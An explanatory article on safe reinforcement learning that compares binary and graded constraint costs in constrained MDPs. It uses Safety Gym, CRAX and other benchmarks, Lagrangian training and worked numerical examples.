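# Binary and graded constraint costs in safe reinforcement learning

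## What is a constraint cost, and how does an agent learn from it?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds requirements, called constraints, that must hold while the agent pursues reward, such as keeping out of a dangerous area. For each constraint, the environment returns another number, the cost, where zero means no violation at that step. Designers can make the cost mark only whether a violation occurred, grow with how bad the violation was, or rise before any violation happens. That choice affects how easily the agent learns, and sometimes which behaviour counts as acceptable.

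### A robot among hazards and vases

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) introduced Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks. One of its robots, Car, has two independently driven wheels and a third that rolls freely. It must drive to a goal circle, and each time it arrives, the simulator places a new goal elsewhere. Hazards and vases lie in the way. Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through, and vases are small blocks that represent fragile objects. The layout changes at random before every run, so memorising a route does not help.

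For this robot, the state is where everything is and how the robot is moving at one moment. An action is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1 that drive the wheels. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that turns a state into probabilities over actions. An episode is one run of 1,000 steps. The robot earns a small reward for moving towards the goal and a larger one for reaching it. Separately, the simulator returns one cost for hazards and another for vases. These two numbers form the cost vector, which has one entry for each constraint. A short cut across a hazard gets the robot to its goal sooner, and only the cost records that the robot entered the hazard.

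The usual mathematical model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP):

$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i \quad \text{for each constraint } i$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected total reward over an episode, and $J_{C_i}(\pi)$ is the expected total of cost $i$. The budget $d_i$ is the highest expected total that constraint $i$ allows. A policy that keeps every constraint within its budget is feasible, and the aim is to find the feasible policy with the most reward. (Many papers discount later steps, so that they count for a little less. The structure stays the same.)

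A feasible robot can still commit violations. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues used a single cost that equalled 1 at each step with any kind of unsafe contact, and they set a budget of 25. A feasible robot could therefore be in violation for 25 steps in 1,000, or 2.5% of the time. Safety Gym itself supplies costs but no budgets, because its designers think the person who builds the system should set the budget.

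### Why safety stays out of the reward

A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the robot enters a hazard, but the right size for that penalty is hard to choose. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) tested fixed penalties on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a circle wider than its safe area. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot pursued reward and incurred very high constraint costs, while with a weight of 5 it kept those costs low but never learned to earn any reward.

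Ray and colleagues argue that nobody can work out the right penalty weight for a desired level of safety without running the training first. With a budget, the designer sets that level directly and the algorithm finds the weight. They add that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which fewer violations no longer make the system usefully safer. A designer can set the budget at that point, whereas a penalty keeps rewarding the agent for reducing violations beyond it.

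Critics of constrained reinforcement learning object that somebody still has to write the cost function, and that a mistake in it produces an unsafe agent just as a mistake in the reward would. Ray and colleagues reply that methods for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs, and that a cost for striking a human should transfer between tasks better than a reward for assembling widgets. The claim about transfer is a conjecture. The reply also leaves part of the objection unanswered, because the meaning of a budget depends on how the cost is defined. A budget of 25 is a count of violating steps if each one costs 1, but it means something quite different if the cost is a distance in metres.

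### Scoring a single hazard

In this example, a robot is at distance $x$ from the centre of a circular hazard of radius $R$. An indicator cost, or binary cost, is 1 inside the hazard and 0 outside. Graded costs take more than two values, and the two main kinds are severity costs and proximity costs. A severity cost is zero outside the hazard and grows as the robot moves deeper inside. A proximity cost starts at a wider radius, $R + w$, so it is positive before the robot reaches the hazard. The signed margin, $R - x$, is the distance to the edge, counted as positive inside the hazard and negative outside. The table lists these values for $R = 1$ and $w = 0.5$.

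| Quantity | Formula | Just outside ($x = 1.2$) | Just inside ($x = 0.9$) | Near the centre ($x = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator cost | $\mathbf{1}[x < R]$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Severity cost | $\max(0, R - x)$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Proximity cost | $\max(0, R + w - x)$ | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Signed margin | $R - x$ | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The signed margin is enough to compute the other three rows, but it can't be recovered from the indicator. The simulator usually has the distance available. In OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, one cost function computes the robot's distance to every hazard and then, by default, reduces the result to 1 or 0.

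A graded cost can measure how close an agent is to danger by probability instead of distance. Achiam and colleagues took an indicator cost and added a learned model's estimate of the probability that the robot would enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. Because the added term is never negative, a policy that keeps the enlarged cost within the budget also keeps the original cost within it, but some policies that satisfied the original constraint no longer qualify.

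The signed margin is awkward as a cost in a CMDP. It is negative whenever the robot is safe, so when costs are summed over an episode, a long stay far from the hazard would offset a drive through the middle of it. The signed margin suits a constraint that must hold at every step, $R - x \le 0$. Control engineers work with similar quantities, called barrier functions, which must stay positive for the system to be safe. Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that reversing the sign of a barrier function and setting the limit to zero turns it into a constraint of this kind.

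### One round of training

Lagrangian methods turn the constrained problem into a contest between two quantities. For one constraint, the objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda \, \bigl( J_C(\pi) - d \bigr)$$

where $\lambda$, the multiplier, is the weight on the cost. It does the work of the penalty weight that a designer would otherwise have to guess, and it moves during training.

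A round begins with the robot driving under its current policy. Ray and colleagues collected 30,000 steps, or thirty episodes, per round for Car. The training program stores the state, action, reward and cost at each step, then averages the total cost per episode across the round to get an estimate, $\hat J_C$.

Next the program fits two critics to these data. The reward critic is a network that estimates how much reward will follow from a given state, and the cost critic does the same for cost. With an indicator cost, the cost critic estimates how many violating steps will follow. Its output can be high for a robot speeding towards a hazard, even though the cost is still zero. Some earlier methods fitted one critic to the reward and the weighted cost together. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) kept two because the multiplier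 can change quickly.

The critics serve as a baseline for judging actions. If an action led to more reward than the reward critic predicted, or to less cost than the cost critic predicted, the program makes that action more probable in similar states. It weighs the two considerations by moving the policy's parameters in the direction

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda} \bigl( \nabla J_R - \lambda \nabla J_C \bigr)$$

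At $\lambda = 0$ the cost has no influence. At $\lambda = 1$ reward and cost have equal weight, and at $\lambda = 4$ the cost has 80% of the weight. Dividing by $1 + \lambda$ keeps a large multiplier from producing a very large step.

Finally the program adjusts the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0, \; \lambda + K(\hat J_C - d)\bigr)$$

Suppose the budget is 25, the learning rate $K$ is 0.01, and the robot averaged 60 violating steps per episode. The multiplier rises by 0.35. If a later batch averages 15, it falls by 0.1. Stooke and colleagues update the multiplier just before the policy update rather than just after it, so that the policy responds to the newest batch.

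The cost at each step shapes the cost critic and, through it, the policy, while the multiplier responds only to the average total cost per episode. Changing how the cost is defined can therefore affect both how well the robot learns which actions are dangerous and what the budget permits.

The multiplier tends to lag because it accumulates past excess, so it is often still high after costs have fallen and still low when they start to climb again. Stooke and colleagues saw costs oscillate or overshoot in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried. They damped the swings by making the multiplier also respond to the current excess and to any rise in cost. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) still finds oscillating multipliers in methods that reuse data from earlier policies, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian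 Methods* (2026) proposes a more elaborate controller for the same problem. This complicates any experiment that compares two kinds of cost, since a policy may miss its budget because of an oscillating multiplier rather than a poor cost signal.

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), developed by Achiam and colleagues, computes its multipliers from scratch at each update. It uses them to find the step with the highest predicted reward that keeps the predicted cost within budget and the new policy close to the previous one. In theory, this limits how far any single update can overshoot the budget.

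CPO has done less well in practice. Achiam and colleagues found that it kept to its constraints better than a Lagrangian baseline, but Ray and colleagues found the reverse across 18 Safety Gym tasks. On a scale where an unconstrained algorithm scores 1, CPO's average excess over the budget was 0.59, against 0.03 or less for two Lagrangian methods. CPO earned more than twice as much reward as either of them, but reward is easier to earn when a robot exceeds its budget. *GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark, also ranks Lagrangian methods ahead of CPO-based ones on safety.

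### What the limit applies to

An expected-total constraint, like the one in the CMDP above, limits the total cost averaged over episodes, so low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones. When *Saute RL* (2022) compared algorithms on a goal task with the Car robot, CPO's mean safety cost was 16.75, but the cost was about 53 or more in the worst tenth of its episodes.

A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode contains any violation, so an episode with one violation counts the same as an episode with many.

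An every-step constraint limits the cost at each step separately, on average or with certainty, so a safe step cannot offset an unsafe one. Training with this constraint can require a multiplier that varies by state, which *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents with a neural network.

Indicator costs connect the first two formulations. Wachi and colleagues note that the probability of at least one violation can never exceed the expected number of violating steps. A budget of 0.05 expected violating steps therefore guarantees that at least 95% of episodes have no violations. A budget of 25 gives no such guarantee, because the bound is far above 1. A severity cost does not provide this kind of bound on its own, since a very shallow breach adds almost nothing to the total.

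Whichever formulation a designer picks, information about violations can be lost at two points between the simulator and the policy. First, an indicator cost replaces a constraint's margin $R - x$ with a 0 or a 1. Second, the cost vector can be reduced to one number, either the summed cost, which adds up the entries, or the any-violation cost, which is 1 if at least one entry is positive. According to notes in the source code of ALF, a reinforcement learning library that loads Safety Gym's benchmark tasks, those tasks turn every positive cost into 1 and use the any-violation cost as the total. A robot that clips the edge of a hazard therefore receives the same cost for that step as a robot that crosses the centre of one while knocking over a vase.

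## Why do many safe reinforcement learning benchmarks return only zero or one?

The practice of returning only zero or one largely goes back to Safety Gym, which most later benchmarks built on. Safety Gym's simulator returns more detail than its designers used in their experiments, so binary costs are common partly because people kept the defaults. There are also good arguments for binary costs, though some apply equally well to certain graded costs.

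### Safety Gym's defaults

Safety Gym has five kinds of object that can be constrained: hazards, vases, pillars (large fixed obstacles), gremlins (moving objects), and buttons (the robot incurs a cost for pressing the wrong one). Whoever builds an environment decides which kinds to include and which of those to constrain. At every step, the simulator returns a separate cost for each constrained kind, plus an aggregate that is either the summed cost or the any-violation cost.

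Ray and colleagues made the cost functions configurable, with indicators as the default, and all their benchmark tasks use the default. In these tasks, the reward responds to every movement towards the goal, while the cost stays at zero until the robot is inside a hazard. The robot can still sense roughly how far away a hazard is. The documentation for Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* task, a later version of the one in Safety Gym, lists 16 simulated distance-sensor readings for hazards and another 16 for vases. With a binary cost, however, the robot has to learn from its own violations how much that distance matters.

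Ray and colleagues' experiments use only the any-violation cost, although a CMDP can give each cost its own budget and the separate costs are available at every step.

How much information this discards depends on the task. The easier versions of the Goal and Push tasks constrain only hazards, so they have no separate costs to combine. The harder version of Goal adds vases and the harder version of Push adds pillars, while both versions of Button constrain hazards, gremlins and wrong buttons. Each version is used with three robots, so the any-violation cost merges two or three requirements in 12 of the 18 benchmark tasks. Ray and colleagues also recommend a shorter set of six tasks for researchers with limited computing power. Four of those six constrain only hazards, so researchers who use the shorter set will encounter the problem of combining costs less often.

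The evaluation adds another yes-or-no judgement. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that exceeds its budget below every agent that keeps to it, regardless of reward. With a budget of 25 violating steps, an agent that averages 26 therefore ranks below one that averages 25 and barely moves. They allow some tolerance for noise when comparing algorithms across many tasks. This rule makes it important that the budget means what the designer thinks it means.

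### What later benchmarks kept and changed

*Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) has 16 tasks built on a free physics engine, some of them borrowed from Safety Gym. Each task has one cost, even if it has several requirements. In the Run tasks, for example, the agent incurs the same cost for crossing the side boundaries and for going too fast. Gronauer leaves separate costs to future work and notes that they would make training more complex.

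The results suggest that each step in the Run tasks has a cost of either 0 or 1. Gronauer trained agents that ignored cost, and their average total costs in the four Run tasks work out to about 232, 485, 460 and 973, in episodes of at most 250, 500, 500 and 1,000 steps respectively. Each total is close to the maximum number of steps but below it, as it would be if the agents incurred a cost of 1 at nearly every step.

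In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Safety Gym on newer software and added more robots, walls that the robot must not cross, and speed limits. Their formal definition again gives each cost its own threshold. They describe the cost for speeding as the Euclidean norm of the robot's velocity, which is its speed. Taken literally, that would be a graded cost that is positive even for a robot well under the limit. They more likely mean that the simulator compares this speed with the limit, since the CRAX benchmark reproduces the task and defines it by a robot model and a speed threshold.

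*GUARD* also extends Safety Gym. It adds floating spherical hazards for robots that move in three dimensions, and "ghosts", dangerous areas that drift towards the robot. Ghosts and hazards share one cost rule. The experiments set the budget to zero because the goal was to train agents with no violations. With a budget of zero, the same policies satisfy the constraint under an indicator cost and a severity cost, since any chance of a violation makes the expected total positive under both. The choice between them could still affect how well agents learn.

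| Benchmark | Form of each cost | One cost or several | Budget in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | Indicator by default, configurable | Separate costs and an aggregate; experiments use the any-violation cost | 25 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | Run totals fit 0 or 1 per step | One cost per task | 25, 10 or 0.2 |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Cost for unsafe contact, entering a hazard, crossing a wall or speeding | Several costs, each with a threshold, in the formal definition | 25 in a comparison with CRAX |
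| GUARD | Cost for entering or touching a dangerous area | Several in the formal definition; results give one figure | 0 |
| CRAX | Indicator in some tasks, severity in others | Weighted terms added into one cost | 25 |

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) departs furthest from Safety Gym's defaults. It runs on graphics processors, which makes training up to 200 times faster than on comparable older benchmarks. Some of its eight tasks are based on Safety-Gymnasium and others are new. The table below gives their costs, where $w$ is a weight that can differ between terms. As before, $x$ is the distance to the centre of a hazard and $R$ is the hazard's radius.

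| Task | Cost at each step | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and Push, solid hazards | $w \sum_i \mathbf{1}[\text{contact with hazard } i]$ | Indicator for each hazard |
| Goal and Push, round hazards | $w \sum_i \max(0, \; 1 - x_i/R_i)$ | Severity |
| Goal and Push, square hazards | $w \sum_i \mathbf{1}[\text{inside hazard } i]$ | Indicator for each hazard |
| Circle | hazard cost $+ \; w \, \mathbf{1}[\text{outside boundary}]$ | Hazard term plus an indicator |
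| Velocity (default) | $w \, \mathbf{1}[v > v_{\max}]$ | Indicator |
| Velocity (alternative) | $w \max(0, \; v - v_{\max})$ | Severity |
| Height | $w \max(0, \; h - h_{\max})/\delta$ | Severity |
| Pathway | $w \sum_i \max_f \, [\max(0, \; 1 - x_{f,i}/R_i)]^2 + w' \, \mathbf{1}[\text{fell}]$ | Severity plus an indicator |
| Reach | $w \sum_i \mathbf{1}[\text{arm touches hazard } i]$ | Indicator for each hazard |
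| Lift | $w \sum_f \mathbf{1}[\text{restricted foot } f \text{ on floor}]$ | Indicator for each foot |

In the Height task, a humanoid robot must move forward under a low ceiling, and $\delta$ sets how quickly the cost rises with height. In Pathway, $f$ stands for one of the robot's feet, so the cost depends on whichever foot is deepest inside each hazard. Tomilin and colleagues use "proximity" for the cost of round hazards, but this cost stays at zero until the robot crosses the edge, so it is a severity cost as defined here.

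The choice of formula changes how much a shallow breach matters. Suppose a robot is a tenth of the way from the edge of a round hazard to its centre. Its cost is 0.1 times the weight in Goal but only 0.01 times the weight in Pathway, where the formula squares that fraction. At nine tenths of the way in, the figures are 0.9 and 0.81, so the cost is 9 times as high as before in Goal and 81 times as high in Pathway. Tomilin and colleagues explain that they wanted grazing the edge of a zone to carry a lower cost than landing squarely in it, and that the smooth cost in Height should encourage the robot to crouch.

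Even the indicator costs in CRAX are often counts. In the hardest version of Lift, a six-legged robot must keep four of its feet off the floor, and the cost is four times as high when all four touch it as when one does. A cost that only recorded whether any violation occurred would be the same in both cases. The sum records how many of the four feet touched the floor at that step, but not which ones.

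### Limits that read as rates

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) argue for indicator costs in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They were interested in computer-controlled video game characters, which a designer might want to look at a marker 90% of the time and keep off lava 99% of the time. They see two difficulties with ordinary CMDPs. A cost can take any form, so a badly designed one can lead to behaviour that nobody foresaw. It is also hard to guess a sensible budget. They cite simulated-robot experiments in which Zhang and colleagues chose their limits only after training an agent without constraints to find the typical range of costs.

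With an indicator, a designer can skip that first training run. If $c_t$ is 1 in a violation and 0 otherwise, its expected value is the probability of a violation at step $t$. Adding these up over an episode of $T$ steps and dividing by $T$ gives

$$\frac{J_C(\pi)}{T} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Pr(\text{violation at step } t)$$

This is the expected share of steps spent in violation, and it always lies between 0 and 1. To keep a character off lava 99% of the time, the designer sets the limit to 0.01.

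With discounting, the total has to be divided by the sum of the discount weights, $Z = \sum_t \gamma^t$, and the resulting rate gives early steps more weight. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 and long episodes, $Z$ is about 100. A rate of 1% then corresponds to a discounted budget of 1, whereas without discounting it corresponds to 10 violating steps in 1,000. Roy and colleagues avoid this uneven weighting by averaging the cost over all the steps in a batch, so every step counts equally.

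For a single round hazard with a weight of 1, CRAX's severity cost lies between 0 and 1, but its average is not the fraction of time the robot spends in the hazard. An average of 0.025 could come from a robot that is at the centre of the hazard 2.5% of the time, or from one that is a tenth of the way from its edge to its centre 25% of the time. To know what a limit of 0.025 permits, the designer would have to look at how trained agents behave.

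It is much harder to judge how strict a limit is when it is 25 units of squared depth than when it is 25 violating steps per 1,000. CRAX's results provide weak evidence of this difficulty. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its average total cost per episode is below 25, whatever the task. At the easiest level, an agent that ignored cost still passed in two of the eight tasks, Height and Pathway, so the limit restricted nothing there. Both tasks have severity costs, but a budget can also be too loose for an indicator cost, and the limit did restrict agents in Goal, where the hazards also have severity costs.

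A designer can understand a constraint stated as a rate, but can't tell from the rate whether any agent can satisfy it or how much reward the agent will lose in the attempt. When Tomilin and colleagues trained a Lagrangian method with budgets of 15, 25 and 35, tightening the budget from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than loosening it to 35 increased it. Designers still need trial runs to find a good compromise between safety and reward, even if they can choose an intelligible limit without them.

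A rate is also easier to compare across benchmarks than a count. Gronauer's Run tasks all have a budget of 25, but the maximum episode length ranges from 250 steps for the simplest robot to 1,000 for the most complex. If each violating step has a cost of 1, the same budget allows violations for 10% of a full-length episode with the simplest robot and 2.5% with the most complex. Steps also differ in duration. In CRAX, one step lasts 0.008 seconds for the simple Point robot and 0.05 seconds for the four-legged Ant, so 25 steps in violation would last 0.2 seconds for Point and 1.25 seconds for Ant.

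Roy and colleagues also favour indicators because they make it easy for a designer to require the opposite behaviour. Suppose an agent incurs a cost whenever it looks at a marker, and the designer later decides that it should look at the marker. Reversing the sign would turn the cost into a bonus, and the agent might prolong the episode to collect more of it, whereas with a penalty it might end the episode early to avoid more. Roy and colleagues suggest replacing the indicator $c$ with $1 - c$, which is 1 whenever the agent looks away. The new cost is still 0 or 1, so the change doesn't give the agent a reason to prolong the episode.

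Any cost between 0 and 1 can be subtracted from one in the same way, but subtracting a severity cost does not produce the opposite requirement. If the robot must stay inside a circle instead of outside it, a robot that is a tenth of the way in meets the requirement, yet one minus CRAX's severity cost would still be 0.9. The designer would need to write a new cost that measures how far outside the circle the robot is.

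### Saturation and equal risk

Ray and colleagues argued for budgets on the grounds that safety saturates. A similar argument could support indicators at a single step, because a robot well clear of a hazard may gain nothing from moving further away, and an indicator gives it no credit for doing so.

Neither an indicator nor a severity cost gives credit for extra distance from the hazard, because both are zero everywhere outside it. Saturation is therefore a reason to avoid the signed margin as a cost, and to avoid proximity costs that start too far out. It does not help a designer choose between an indicator and a severity cost, which differ only inside the hazard. The indicator is constant there, so it fits cases where a deeper violation does no additional harm, such as pressing a wrong button. It generally does not fit speed limits, because exceeding a limit by more usually does more harm.

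Ray and colleagues also recommend measuring safety during training by the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. They prefer to count all of the cost, though some researchers count only the part above the budget. They argue that equal sums of costs typically correspond to equal amounts of risk. With indicator costs, the cost rate is the share of training steps spent in violation.

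Suppose two robots each spend 25 steps inside a hazard with a radius of 1 metre, one 0.1 metres inside the edge and the other 0.9 metres inside. Each has a total indicator cost of 25, but their total severity costs are 2.5 and 22.5. If harm grows in proportion to depth, the second robot's risk is nine times the first's, even though their indicator costs are equal.

Severity costs rest on a similar assumption, though. With a cost proportional to depth, 225 steps near the edge count for as much as 25 steps near the centre. With the squared cost from Pathway, it would take 2,025 steps near the edge to match those 25. At most one of these can be right for a given hazard, and the designer may have no way to tell which. With an indicator, the designer doesn't have to guess how harm grows with depth. When people supply the costs, it is also often easier for them to label a situation as safe or unsafe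 than to put a number on it.

Indicators also make it easy to add up different kinds of violations. Depth inside a hazard is a length, whereas touching a vase either happens or does not. To add the two, the designer has to decide how many centimetres of depth are as bad as one contact with a vase, as CRAX does with its weights. With indicators, the designer can count the steps with a violation. This still treats a step in a hazard as exactly as bad as a step touching a vase, but anyone reading the results can see that judgement.

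### From a budget to the chance of any violation

For some systems the number of violating steps matters less than whether a violation happens at all. For such systems, the useful property of an indicator cost is the bound that Wachi and colleagues point out, and it takes only a short argument to derive. Let $N$ be the number of violating steps in an episode, which for an indicator is also the total cost. An episode without violations has $N = 0$, and every other episode has $N$ of at least 1. So if we score each episode 1 for containing a violation and 0 for not containing one, the score is never larger than $N$. Averaging over episodes gives

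$$\Pr(N \ge 1) \; \le \; \mathbb{E}[N] = J_C(\pi) \; \le \; d$$

This is why a budget of 0.05 keeps violations to at most 5% of episodes, while the common budget of 25 does not limit the share of episodes with a violation.

It is possible to say exactly how the budget relates to this probability. The expected number of violating steps equals the probability that an episode contains a violation, multiplied by the average number of violating steps in the episodes that do:

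$$\mathbb{E}[N] = \Pr(N \ge 1) \times \mathbb{E}[N \mid N \ge 1]$$

A robot can use up an average budget of 25 violations per 1,000-step episode in different ways. It might commit 25 violations in every episode, which makes the probability of a violation in any given episode 100%. Or it might commit none in 39 episodes out of 40 and spend the whole of the fortieth inside a hazard, which makes that probability 2.5%. In both cases the robot is in violation for 2.5% of all steps.

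A budget of 25 does limit long violations. By the same reasoning as before, the probability of $k$ or more violating steps is at most $d/k$, so at most a quarter of episodes can have 100 or more violating steps, and at most 5% can have 500 or more. That may be enough for a robot that scuffs the floor when it enters a hazard, but not for one that might injure somebody.

The bound also holds for any cost that is zero when there is no violation and at least 1 when there is. For example, a designer could set the cost to $1 + (R - x)$ inside the hazard and to zero outside. This cost grows with depth, but because even a shallow violation costs at least 1, a budget of 0.05 would still keep the probability of any violation to 5% or less. The constraint is stricter than with the plain indicator because each violating step uses more of the budget, so some policies that passed with the indicator would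 fail.

The result extends to several constraints. With the any-violation cost, a budget of 0.05 limits the probability of any violation to 5%. Separate budgets that add up to 0.05 give the same guarantee, because the probability that at least one constraint is violated is at most the sum of the probabilities for each. A designer can therefore keep the costs separate and choose how to divide the 5% between hazards and vases.

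These guarantees concern the true expected cost, which nobody observes directly. At 95% confidence, a policy that completes 30 episodes without a violation could still have a true violation probability of almost 10%. Ruling out 5% takes about 60 episodes without a violation. Tomilin and colleagues evaluate each final policy on 128 episodes, which would be enough to do this.

Training with such a small budget is harder than checking the result. In the thirty-episode rounds that Ray and colleagues used for Car, a policy exactly at a budget of 0.05 would average 1.5 violating steps per round, and they could all come from a single episode. The cost estimate used to update the multiplier would then be zero in most rounds and far over budget in a few.

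Gronauer's Gather tasks come closer to this regime than most. Agents collect apples and avoid bombs with a budget of 0.2, so if each bomb costs 1, they can touch one in at most 20% of episodes. A Lagrangian method that beat the other constrained algorithms in 10 of the 16 tasks did worse in Gather, which Gronauer suggests is because both rewards and costs are sparse there. The method exceeded the budget by 9% with one robot and by 35% with another, but stayed within it with the other two. The other three constrained algorithms stayed within the budget with all four robots, so small budgets can be met. However, when GUARD's experiments set the budget to zero, both the Lagrangian methods and those based on CPO struggled to eliminate violations.

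## What does a zero-or-one cost leave out about a single constraint?

A zero-or-one cost does not record how deep a robot went into a hazard or, if it stayed outside, how close it came. Leaving out depth can change which policies count as acceptable, while leaving out closeness mostly makes it harder for the robot to learn where the hazards are.

### Four drives past one hazard

Suppose four robots each drive in a straight line near a hazard of radius 1. Robot A passes just inside the edge, 0.9 from the centre, at a speed of 0.1 per step. Robot B drives through the centre at 0.25 per step. Robot C misses the edge by 0.01, and robot D misses it by 2.

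If a robot's path comes within $b$ of the centre, the part of the path inside the hazard has length $2\ell$, where $\ell = \sqrt{1 - b^2}$. Treating time as continuous, a robot with speed $v$ has these totals:

$$\text{indicator total} = \frac{2\ell}{v}, \qquad \text{depth total} = \frac{1}{v} \int_{-\ell}^{\ell} \Bigl( 1 - \sqrt{b^2 + s^2} \Bigr) \, ds$$

A travels 0.87 inside the hazard in 8.7 steps. The integral for A is about 0.0575, so its depth total is about 0.575. B travels 2 inside the hazard in 8 steps, at an average depth of 0.5, so its depth total is 4.

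| Robot | Indicator total | Depth total | Worst signed margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, clips the edge slowly | 8.7 | 0.575 | 0.1 |
| B, crosses the centre quickly | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| C, misses by 0.01 | 0 | 0 | −0.01 |
| D, misses by 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

B has the lower indicator total, even though its depth total is about seven times A's. The indicator total measures time in violation, so a robot can reduce it by driving faster. A would only have to speed up from 0.1 to 0.11 per step to match B's indicator total.

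Whether this ranking is wrong depends on the harm. If the hazard were a patch of floor with uniform radiation, the dose would depend only on time, and B would be safer. If it were a pond that gets deeper towards the middle, A would be safer.

Under a severity cost, a robot can still lower its total by moving faster. Doubling its speed halves both totals, and at 2 per step B's depth total would be 0.5, lower than A's. Only the worst margin is the same at every speed. If speed itself causes harm, as in a collision, the designer needs a cost that includes speed.

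### When the choice of cost changes what is allowed

If one policy always drives like A and another always drives like B, with one pass per episode, then only B's policy is feasible under an indicator cost with a budget of 8.2, while only A's is feasible under a severity cost with a budget of 1.

Any indicator budget that allows A's cost of 8.7 also allows B's cost of 8, so no indicator budget can permit A's graze and forbid B's crossing. A designer who wants to permit one and forbid the other needs a cost that depends on depth.

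With a budget of zero, such as GUARD's, the difference disappears. This holds for any cost that is zero at every safe step and positive at every violating step, because a total that is never negative has an average of zero only if it is zero with probability 1:

$$J_C(\pi) = 0 \iff \Pr\Bigl(\sum_t c_t > 0\Bigr) = 0 \iff \Pr(\text{any violation}) = 0$$

The size of the cost does not appear in the last expression, so an indicator and a severity cost allow the same policies. In Wachi and colleagues' terms, this means each constraint can be transformed into the other. The argument also holds with discounting, as long as every step has positive weight.

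Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2026), in *SB-TRPO*, use this fact to replace the requirement that an agent never violate a constraint with an ordinary CMDP whose budget is zero. They do this because computing the probability of a violation over an unlimited horizon is usually infeasible. In their view, positive budgets suit costs such as battery use or wear, but make no sense where any violation would be a catastrophe.

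Trained agents often end up with a total cost near zero rather than exactly zero, as they did in GUARD. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) reports the same for both CPO and a Lagrangian method. The choice of cost matters again near zero, because a small indicator total limits the share of episodes with a violation, while a small depth total does not.

A proximity cost does not meet the conditions of the proof, because it is positive at some safe steps. Suppose two hazards have a gap of 0.8 between their edges, and the proximity cost starts 0.5 from each edge. A small robot driving through the middle is 0.4 from both hazards and never touches either, but it incurs a cost of 0.1 for each. With a budget of zero, the robot cannot use the gap, so if the gap is the only route to the goal, every feasible policy fails the task.

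He and colleagues tried a more extreme version, which assigns a cost to every step that brings the agent closer to the nearest hazard, however far away. CPO soon stopped committing violations under this cost, but earned much less reward.

A proximity cost does not rule out any useful behavior if it applies only to states from which the robot can no longer avoid the hazard. Distance alone does not identify those states, because a fast robot needs more room to stop than a slow one.

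### Learning from zeros and ones

People sometimes say that indicator costs provide no gradient, because the cost is flat on both sides of the edge. This is wrong for the policy-gradient methods that most safe reinforcement learning uses. They estimate how the expected total cost changes with the policy's parameters $\theta$ from

$$\nabla_\theta J_C = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[ \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \sum_{k \ge t} c_k \Bigr]$$

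The derivative applies to each action's probability, and the costs enter only as numbers that the simulator returned. Kanwar and colleagues' method similarly differentiates the ratio of each sampled action's new probability to its old one, weighted by an estimate of how much the action raised the cost.

The expected cost can also vary smoothly even though the cost itself jumps. Suppose a hazard has radius 1, and a robot's distance from its centre as it passes is normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation 0.2. The probability that the robot enters the hazard is $\Phi((1 - m)/0.2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Raising $m$ from 1.2 to 1.3 lowers that probability from 16% to 7%, so there is a clear direction in which to improve the policy.

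The "no gradient" claim is true of methods that differentiate the cost function, for example through a differentiable simulator, because the slope of an indicator is zero everywhere except at the edge. It can also hold for a deterministic policy in a fixed layout, where a small change in steering usually doesn't change the number of violating steps. Safety Gym's random layouts help smooth out the jumps in that number.

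For policy-gradient methods, the real difficulty is that violations become rare. If $m$ rises to 1.62, the robot enters the hazard in about 1 episode in 1,000. With thirty episodes per training round, the probability that a round contains no violation is

$$0.999^{30} \approx 0.97$$

In 97% of rounds, then, every cost is zero, so the formula above gives a cost gradient of exactly zero. About one round in 34 contains a violation, or one per million steps if episodes last 1,000 steps. In such a round, one violating episode in thirty gives an estimated violation rate about 33 times the true rate.

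A severity cost does not help here, because it is zero in the same 97% of rounds. A proximity cost that starts 0.5 from the edge helps because, with $m = 1.62$, about 27% of episodes come that close, and the chance that none of thirty episodes does is about 1 in 15,000.

The rarity of violations is a problem only if the budget is strict. With a budget of 25 violating steps per episode, an agent that enters a hazard once in 1,000 episodes has nothing left to learn about safety. Early in training, when the agent still enters hazards often, even an indicator cost is informative. The signal fades as the agent improves, which makes the last few violations the hardest to remove. He and colleagues compare this to the problem of learning from sparse rewards.

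A zero-or-one cost can also keep an agent too cautious. With a budget of zero, the simple multiplier update described earlier can raise the multiplier after a violation but can never lower it, because no round has a cost below zero. Kanwar and colleagues point out that agents struggle to recover from excessive caution once penalties have grown, particularly when costs are sparse or binary. A robot that keeps far from every hazard incurs no cost, so it cannot tell how much closer it could safely go.

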